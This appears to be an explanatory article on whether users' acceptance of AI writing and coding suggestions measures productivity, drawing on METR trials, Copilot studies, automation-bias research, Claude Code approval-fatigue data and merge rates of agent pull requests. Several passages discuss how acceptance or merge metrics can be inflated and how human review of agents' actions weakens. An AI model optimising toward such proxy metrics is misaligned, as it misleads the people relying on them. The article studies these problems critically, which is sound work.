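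When Chitnis and colleagues put these time penalties into the simulation, the best threshold was zero, so the system should always show its top candidate. A wrong guess slows the user so little that a four-character suggestion is worth showing if it is right one time in 40. But real users don't like constant suggestions. Chitnis and colleagues cite Quinn and Zhai (2016), who found that suggestions could slow people's typing, but that users often preferred having them because writing took less effort. Chitnis and colleagues advise researchers to stop treating speed as the only goal.

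The result depends on conditions that favour showing every suggestion. The delays come from people using keyboards, but the simulation divides them by 521 milliseconds, the time it takes to handwrite a character. Most people type faster than that, so a 50-millisecond delay slows them relatively more. The participants were also copying sentences, so a suggestion was either right or wrong, and the simulated user never accepts different wording. If Maya accepted "get back to you soon" in place of "sign it by Friday", the system would earn reward for all 20 characters, although she would have typed only 17 and the message would no longer include her deadline.

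### How Google and Microsoft use acceptances now

Microsoft has moved away from showing predictions to everyone. When it launched text predictions in the web version of Outlook, it said users accepted nearly 50% of them, according to Petri, a news site for IT professionals. Microsoft also said it focused on "high value inserts", so it may have reached this rate partly by holding back weaker suggestions.

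In July 2025 Microsoft began turning text prediction off by default in new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web, even for people who were using it. Its *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025) says the change was meant to improve user control and "reduce unintended suggestions". In September 2026 the company extended the change to Word and older versions of Outlook. Its *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* says that some people find predictions useful while others prefer to write without interruptions.

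Neither announcement gives a newer acceptance rate, and the rate may have fallen since the launch. Even if it is still near 50%, many people could dislike the feature, because anyone who turns it off is no longer counted. A low rate isn't necessarily a problem either. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a communication aid for people who type instead of speaking, which suggests a continuation after nearly every word. Most suggestions go unused by design, and the user can accept just the first few words of a suggestion, which can be up to 55 words long.

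Both companies still use records of what people accept. Microsoft may use optional diagnostic data, in aggregate, to train text predictions, though these data exclude the contents of files. Microsoft's *Connected experiences and your content* says that Editor, its writing assistant, stores some of its spelling and grammar corrections and whether the user accepted them. If someone repeatedly ignores advice to spell out contractions, Editor learns to stop giving it. It is reasonable to infer that the person doesn't want the advice, because the choice is narrow and comes up often. Ignoring a text prediction is harder to interpret, since Microsoft's *Use text predictions in Outlook for Windows* tells users to dismiss one by continuing to type.

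Google personalises Gmail's writing tools using what people write. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says that suggestions follow "the way you normally write", and *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes a similar feature that matches whole drafts to the tone and style of a user's earlier emails. Those emails can contain suggestions that the user accepted, so unless Google filters these out, a phrase the user accepted once without much thought could later count as part of their style.

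Google may also use anonymised or aggregated records from many users, such as whether they accept spelling suggestions, to improve features like spell check and autocomplete, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. Google doesn't train its Gemini models on people's emails and documents without permission.

People who join Workspace Experiments, an opt-in programme for trying new features, share much more data. When they choose a suggested reply in Gmail, Google stores it with the email thread and any feedback, and may use the data to develop machine learning. One can judge from the thread whether the reply suited the conversation, but not whether the user would have written something else without the suggestion.

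## Whether accepted suggestions mean faster work

Pressing Tab saves keystrokes, but typing is only part of a programming task. A programmer can accept a suggestion in a second and then spend five minutes finding out that it is wrong. Companies that use the acceptance rate to measure productivity are in effect relying on an argument with three premises:

1. People who accept a larger share of suggestions feel more productive.
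2. People who feel more productive really do get more done.
3. The pattern across users also holds for a single tool, so if a company adjusts its assistant to raise the rate, its users will get more done.

The 2022 Copilot survey supports the first premise, though the correlation is only 0.24. The other two premises need different evidence, because a survey of opinions doesn't measure how long the work took.

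### METR's trial of 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared programmers' impressions with the time they actually spent (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the programmer could use AI.

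On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

METR fixed the tasks in advance because AI can inflate other measures of output. People may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into several pull requests. With the tasks fixed, METR could compare times directly:

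change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so METR adjusted for how long the programmers had expected each task to take without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
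| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers believed that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken them about 80 minutes with it, but the measured average was about 119. That average relied on hours they reported themselves, but the lengths of their screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown. The extra time doesn't seem to have improved the work, since the pull requests looked similar in quality with and without AI.

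### What the programmers accepted

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. (Some accounts of the trial say 39%, but in the paper that number is the economists' forecast.) A rate just under 44% would be well above the 27% in the Copilot survey, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Cursor often makes larger edits in response to a prompt. Still, a manager watching only the acceptance rate would have had little reason to suspect a slowdown.

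Programmers often spent time reviewing, testing or modifying code that they later rejected. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the solution by hand. Programmers also spent time on the code they accepted. Three-quarters said they read every line of it, all said they had to modify it, and 56% often made major changes.

METR labelled what people were doing in a sample of the screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, that is roughly 11 minutes of checking and five of waiting. An acceptance log doesn't record this time or the time spent writing prompts.

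The programmers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free to work without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that they used it too much because they overestimated how much it helped. The programmers may also have been giving up speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If so, acceptances may reflect fairly accurately what programmers like to work with but reveal little about their speed.

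The slowdown also depended on the setting. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The AI lacked the undocumented knowledge that the programmers had built up over years. They lost more time on familiar kinds of tasks than on unfamiliar ones. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects.

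Critics objected that many participants were still learning Cursor, which only 44% had used before, but METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer later told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial, and including their tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

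The programmers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they could still tell which tasks suited it. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they expected more help from AI, and it disappeared where they expected the most. Even if programmers consistently overestimate how much AI helps, their impressions could therefore be useful for ranking tasks, and perhaps tools. But these were forecasts about tasks, so they don't show that the people who feel most productive, or accept the most suggestions, are the fastest.

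### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR considers the results unreliable. The estimates that METR (2026) published for the two trials are:

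| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. The figures probably also understate its benefit, because more programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

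To see how this biases the result, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total by 20%, from 20 hours to 16. If the programmer leaves two of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 12.5%, from 16 hours to 14. If the programmer leaves out all four, the trial shows no saving.

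METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Time also became harder to measure, because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up open-source programmers by late 2025 and that its estimates of the speedup are likely a lower bound, but it calls the data very weak evidence for how much the benefit had grown since the first trial. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more to the argument about acceptance, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging how much time they save.

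### Evidence from later in 2026

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people take on extra work once it becomes quick to do. A researcher might spend an hour with AI building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one. Every accepted line of that dashboard would count as a success in the assistant's log.

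METR doubts that even the estimates of value are accurate. Its staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

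METR has also tried giving everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on this task, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

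METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of a whole company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

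These results make it likely that current AI tools speed up at least some technical work. They don't show that people can judge how large the gain is, and none of the studies used acceptance to measure the gain.

### Company experiments

Some earlier trials had found clear gains in speed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, typical of work at a large company, and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Both trials measured time on a fixed task, as METR did, but the researchers chose the tasks, and the participants didn't have years of experience with the code, which would have given them an advantage over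 the AI.

The largest experiments took place during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot and compared them with developers without it. Across 4,867 developers, access increased completed tasks by 26%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), which summarises the research, the gains were concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no speed-up, which is closer to the result of METR's first trial than the 26% average is.

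Random assignment is a strength because it keeps the results from merely reflecting more energetic developers choosing Copilot. The outcome is harder to interpret because the experiments used pull requests, commits and builds (runs that turn source code into a working program) as stand-ins for completed tasks, as Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*. Some of the 26% could therefore reflect a change in how people divide up their work, as Becker and colleagues object, but the totals don't show how much.

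The companies also randomised access to Copilot, not acceptance of its suggestions. A developer may reject a suggestion and still benefit because it reminded them of a function they had forgotten, or may accept one and lose time on it. The experiments therefore support giving developers Copilot, but they don't show that developers who accepted more suggestions gained more.

Counts of activity can rise even when teams finish no more work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports that 82.3% of surveyed developers felt AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, the number of characters typed by AI users grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This shows that AI users wrote more code, but it doesn't measure whether they finished more work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, describes records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but the time spent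 reviewing pull requests grew several times faster than those gains.

The automation company CircleCI found a similar gap in 28 million runs of its customers' build and test processes, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Overall activity rose by 59%, but for the median team it fell by 7% on the main branch, the shared code where teams merge finished work.

### Two years of commits in Norway

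Stray and colleagues tested the second premise more directly by linking what developers felt to what they did. They studied NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public-sector organisation. Their data cover 26,317 commits by 39 developers, 25 of whom used Copilot, from a year before its introduction to a year after.

Developers who adopted Copilot were already more active than those who didn't, and their activity showed no statistically significant change after they adopted it. Before the introduction, future users added an average of 188 lines of code a week, compared with 80 for the others, and committed more than twice as often. Afterward, users added 200 lines a week and non-users about 70. Comparing only the later figures would make it look as if Copilot had nearly tripled output.

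Even so, none of the Copilot users reported a fall in productivity, and most felt slightly more productive, including some who were committing less often than before. The correlation between perceived improvement and the change in weekly commits was 0.17 and not statistically significant, though with only 25 people the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Commits are also an imperfect measure of productivity. In interviews, some developers described benefits that commits wouldn't capture, such as less searching for syntax and a smoother working day. The study therefore gives no support to the idea that developers' feelings of productivity matched their output, but it doesn't prove those feelings wrong.

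### Raising the rate for the same people

The third premise could be false even if feeling productive were a perfect guide to output. The Copilot survey compared different people using the same tool, so its findings may not hold when a company changes the tool for the same people.

Suppose programmers who write routine code accept 40% of suggestions and finish a typical task in six hours, while programmers who write unusual code accept 20% and take eight. Across users, an acceptance rate 20 percentage points higher goes with tasks that take two hours less. The company then hides the assistant's weakest suggestions, and both groups' acceptance rates rise by ten points. The programmers save only the time they used to spend looking at the weak suggestions, minus any time those suggestions saved, because their code is as routine or unusual as before. A manager who relied on the pattern across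 users would wrongly expect everyone to save an hour per task. Repeating the comparison would not reveal the mistake, because the difference between the two groups is also unchanged.

Stable differences between people do seem to matter. Jiang and colleagues could predict most acceptances from facts such as a developer's past behaviour and the project, without reading the suggested code. Hiding weak suggestions raises the acceptance rate without changing how enthusiastic anyone is about AI, so if enthusiasm explains part of the survey's correlation, it has the same effect as routine work in the example.

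Some ways of raising the acceptance rate should save time. A better model may offer code that needs less checking, so programmers may accept more of it. Splitting each suggestion in two also raises the rate, as Ziegler and colleagues pointed out, but gives the programmer nothing extra. A company therefore has to know what raised the rate before it can treat the increase as an improvement.

The risk grows when a measure becomes a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer emailed staff in June 2025 with the goal of doubling engineering productivity through AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Engineers can raise that number without finishing more work by splitting their changes into smaller pull requests. Similarly, the maker of an assistant can raise the acceptance rate by changing what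 the assistant shows, and users may not notice.

A direct test of the third premise would randomly assign programmers to two versions of an assistant, one adjusted to raise its acceptance rate, and time them on tasks chosen in advance. METR's comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 has nearly this design, though it compares two models rather than two settings of one assistant. Such a test needs many tasks to give a precise result. METR's first trial used 246, and the interval around its estimated slowdown still ran from 2% to 39%. The width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so making it a tenth as wide would take about 25,000 tasks. Most updates to an assistant probably change people's speed by only a few per cent, so timing each one would be very expensive, whereas the software records acceptances automatically.

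## Acceptance without review

An acceptance is evidence about a suggestion only if the user judged it at some point, and users often press Tab without doing so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations without checking them enough. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare, long before language models existed.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows automated advice that is wrong, as when a programmer accepts a faulty line of code. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't detect it, as when a programmer overlooks a missing password check because the assistant never flagged it.

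The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. If programmers behave in the same way, they will check less as assistants improve.

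### Four reasons to press Tab

Recall the programmer who accepted a line that averages a list of numbers and fails if the list is empty. There are at least four explanations for that key press:

- **Automation bias.** The programmer assumed that the line was right because the assistant usually is, although empty lists are common in this project.
- **Justified trust.** An earlier line already rules out empty lists, and automated tests cover the function, so there was little reason to study the suggestion.
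- **Deferred checking.** The programmer wanted to see the line in place and meant to read it afterwards.
- **A draft to rework.** The programmer saw the flaw at once, but found it quicker to accept the line and add a check than to type everything.

Whether trust is justified depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose checking a suggestion takes 20 seconds and always finds any error, while a missed error wastes ten minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than one suggestion in 30 is wrong. If the likely error is a security vulnerability that would take days to clean up, checking is worthwhile even when errors are much rarer.

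Later edits can show that a user accepted a suggestion as a draft to rework, and sometimes that the user accepted it first and checked it afterward. But automation bias and justified trust look the same in the log, because in both cases the user leaves the text unchanged.

### Accepting first and checking later

The most detailed observations of deferred checking are from the early days of Copilot. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers short coding tasks, then asked them to watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing between logged events. One of the 12 labels, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so later.

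Programmers accepted some suggestions before checking them, partly because Copilot showed suggestions in plain grey, and code is easier to read once the editor colours it. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and a line could refer to a function it hadn't yet written, so it made sense to accept several lines and judge them together. Length doesn't seem to have been the reason, since the suggestions programmers checked later were about as long as the ones they checked before accepting.

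The programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions they deferred thinking about, compared with 34% of all suggestions. The 98% is high almost by definition, because the "deferring thought" label describes accepting a suggestion. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred, but only 18% of those they had verified first. They checked just over half of the deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them, and may have checked the rest later or never.

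Deferral also hides much of the checking. Verifying a deferred suggestion took an average of 3.3 seconds up to the key press, and 15.2 seconds including checking afterwards. A company that estimated the verification time of these suggestions from how long they stayed on the screen would miss more than three-quarters of it.

The participants labelled 61 segments as deferral and accepted about 350 suggestions, so deferral probably accounted for around one acceptance in six. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates. They recommend measuring persistence, although this measure still counts suggestions that nobody reads. The study was small, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot.

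In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used the same sessions to test how much acceptance depends on what the programmer is doing. A model that used only logged information predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time. Adding the programmers' own labels, which an ordinary log doesn't contain, raised accuracy to 83.6%. Some of this gain comes from the deferral label, which nearly always means acceptance. The other labels matter too, because people accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code.

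Low survival of accepted code can mean that developers check and rework it after accepting it, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of careless acceptance. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers accept AI output easily at first but keep only 52% of suggestions, and uses it to support a warning about automation bias. Later checking explains the finding at least as well, because developers who remove about half of what they accepted have evidently looked at it, and automation bias would tend to leave more of the code in place.

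### What happens to the acceptance rate as people review less

Suppose that 60% of a model's suggestions are good, that people who review a suggestion always judge it correctly, and that they accept every suggestion they don't review. If they review everything, they accept 60%. If they review one suggestion in five, chosen at random, they reject only the bad ones in that fifth, which are 8% of the total, and accept the other 92%. In general, if *g* is the share of good suggestions and *r* is the share that people review,

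acceptance rate = 1 − *r*(1 − *g*)

The table compares this model with a better one, whose suggestions are good 80% of the time.

| Share reviewed | Acceptance rate, 60% good | Acceptance rate, 80% good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 20% | 92% | 96% | 4 points |
| 5% | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The gap between the two models' acceptance rates is proportional to the share of suggestions that users review. A company can partly make up for a low review rate by collecting more data. If users review one in five suggestions, the company needs about seven times as many suggestions to tell the models apart as reliably as with full review.

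More data won't show which model is better if users review the two models' suggestions at different rates. Suppose users accept every suggestion they don't check, and when they do check, they accept 80% of the better model's suggestions and 60% of the worse model's. If they check half of the better model's suggestions because it is new to them, and a fifth of the worse model's because they are used to it, the better model has an acceptance rate of 90% and the worse one 92%.

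Individual acceptances also become much less informative. When people review one in five suggestions, they accept 92 of every 100 from the weaker model, and 32 of those 92 are bad. An accepted suggestion therefore has a 65% chance of being good, only slightly higher than the 60% chance for any suggestion from that model. The eight rejected suggestions are all bad, so rejections are as informative as before, but there are few of them.

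Real reviewers make mistakes, and they don't choose what to review at random. They may look hardest at whatever seems suspicious, which protects the code better but can make the acceptance rate even less useful. If one model makes 40 bad suggestions in every 100 and a better one makes 20, people who review 20 from each and always pick bad ones will reject 20 from each. Both models then have an acceptance rate of 80%, although the weaker one leaves 20 bad suggestions in the code and the better one leaves none.

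The assumption that people accept whatever they don't review fits agents that stop and wait for approval. With autocomplete, people often ignore what they haven't read, as the many unaccepted suggestions in Copilot's logs indicate. If they ignored everything they hadn't read, the acceptance rate would be *r* × *g*, or 12% and 16% for the two models when people review one suggestion in five. Both rates would be low instead of high, but the gap between the models would again be four points.

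People may review less as assistants write more code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyzes discussions in which practitioners say that the number of reviewers and their attention haven't grown with the amount of code. Some find reading AI-written code for a few hours more tiring than writing their own for longer, and they can't ask an author what the code was meant to do. These are opinions, not measurements of how much people review. If a team's output doubled while its reviewing time stayed the same, the share it reviewed could fall from 40% to 20%. With the weaker model, its acceptance rate would then rise from 84% to 92%, which a dashboard would show as an improvement.

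### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these permission prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the work plans that Claude Code presented.

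An approval rate of 97% could mean that users were careful and only 3% of the agent's requests were unacceptable, or that 15% were unacceptable and users reviewed only a fifth of the requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many people approve by reflex.

The rejected plans show that users will refuse something when they care about it. Users aren't necessarily neglecting the other prompts, though, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message triggers about ten actions on average. Plans therefore come up less often than permission prompts, and they concern what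 to do, which users tend to decide themselves.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

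This is much better evidence of approval without review than the 97%, because everyone should have refused the planted command. It may exaggerate the problem, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a change that reduced the number of prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people handle them badly.

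Approving an action differs from accepting code. Someone who lets an agent run the project's tests has agreed only that running them is safe, and may discard all of the agent's code if they fail. Letting the agent change a file is closer to accepting its code, but the user can still inspect the finished work and undo it. The 97% figure therefore shouldn't be compared with Copilot's acceptance rate of about 30% as if both measured how much people like the output. It is an example of how people can approve a stream of similar requests with little judgment.

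### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. The approval rate excludes these sessions because it covers only the prompts that people still see.

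Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but a higher rate per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a message from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If long-standing users also give the agent more to do in each turn, their interruption rate of 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per action than newer users' 5%. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

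Interruptions are not always rejections either. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to carry on alone, which is closer to success than failure.

### Evidence that people still check

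People using coding agents on real projects don't seem to accept everything passively. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that Claude Code users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. The share was about the same in "vibe coding" sessions, where people relied on the agent to write all the code. Users interrupted the agent outright much less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites the same research as finding that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits.

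However, users can object to a result without reading the code, for example by telling the agent that a button doesn't work. The objections are good evidence that people judge the results, but weaker evidence that they review the code.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring review. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. Some passages were labeled as AI-written, though people had written all the code. Each passage was labeled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

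Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for a complicated 25-line passage but made little difference for very short ones. If people simply accepted AI code without review, one would expect them to spend less time on passages with the label.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so by this measure participants didn't read the labelled code more thoroughly, although many said they had. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether people found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped. It might have, since in earlier work they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

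The participants also knew that their job was to review, and had up to ten minutes for each file. The experiment therefore shows how people read code they have set out to check, but not how often a busy programmer decides to check a suggestion.

For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 developers, mostly recruited from university courses, a 25-minute programming task in Python or Java. Of these, 62 could use any AI assistant they liked and 14 worked without one. As in Mozannar's study, the participants then labelled recordings of their own sessions.

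Wu and colleagues describe a pattern they call "trust but verify", in which developers take the AI's code as a starting point and then test or change it. Compared with the group without AI, AI users spent about seven percentage points more of their labelled intervals evaluating suggestions and about ten points more running code. They spent about 15 points less reading and trying to understand something. Many pasted in the AI's code, ran it and moved on if it seemed to work.

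The researchers did not assign the groups at random, and the people who worked without AI had rarely or never used it for programming, so some of these differences may have existed before the task. Participants' attitudes to checking also varied widely. One said they always needed to double-check ChatGPT's answers, while another said, "ChatGPT is always right", and blamed their own prompts for any bad output.

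Running code is often a better check than reading it, but it finds only the problems that show up in that run. The averaging function works until someone gives it an empty list. Of the 62 developers using AI, 32 thought they had completed every part of their task, but only ten got every part right, so most of those who thought they had finished were keeping code that didn't fully work. None of the 14 developers without AI got every part right, so the AI may well have helped.

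## Merged, rejected and reverted pull requests as feedback on coding agents

When a coding agent opens a pull request, the main feedback on its work is whether people merge it, close it or later revert it. Each decision covers much more code than accepting a suggested line does. In a sample from public projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found a median of 63 changed lines per pull request for OpenAI's Codex and 495 for Claude Code. The research group Epoch AI estimates that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor to OpenAI's public Codex project produces changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

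People probably think harder about merging a pull request than about pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, but the merge decision is also more difficult to learn from. If a maintainer closes a 495-line pull request because of one bad function, all 495 lines count as rejected. Each merge, rejection or revert also has more than one possible explanation.

| Event | What it shows most directly | What else may explain it |
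|---|---|---|
| Merge | Someone with the right to merge wanted the change | Nobody reviewed it, or a reviewer repaired it first |
| Closure without a merge | The project didn't take this version | A duplicate, an experiment or a long silence |
| Failed test | The code didn't produce the result that the test expects | A fault in the testing system, or a test that is too strict |
| Revert | Someone later undid the change | A redesign or a change of plan |

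### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on these events uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, up to August 2025. The agents are Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin. For 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), the dataset also includes reviews, comments, code changes and a timeline of events. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version with 2.7 million pull requests.

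*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. Copilot's rate is low partly because it counts pull requests that were still undecided. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes these and reports a rate of 55.0% for Copilot. Codex opened about half of the pull requests analysed in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), so an average over all agents may mostly reflect Codex's results.

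Merge rates may differ between agents for reasons other than code quality. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may discard bad work before it becomes a pull request.

The same developer often makes the final decision too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of people's. Other accounts reviewed or commented on only 39.7% of agents' pull requests. Many merges are therefore more like a programmer accepting a suggestion than an independent review, but they are still evidence that the person who asked for the change wanted the result.

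Merge rates also depend heavily on the project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of agent-written pull requests that didn't disclose the agent, compared with 78.9% of people's. Within the same project, and allowing for the size and date of the change, the rate for these agents was four percentage points lower than people's. Their overall rate seems to be higher because they worked more in projects that merge most pull requests. When pull requests did disclose an agent, the rate within the same project was about ten points lower than people's, though this doesn't show whether reviewers disliked the label or the code.

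Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Projects merged 31% to 37% of these fixes when the agent had a poor or short record with that project, and 70% when it had a good one. Including tests in the fix made no difference. A company that rewarded its agent for every merge would therefore partly reward it for the projects people happened to use it in. Comparing pull requests within one project would remove some of this distortion.

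### Why projects reject agents' work

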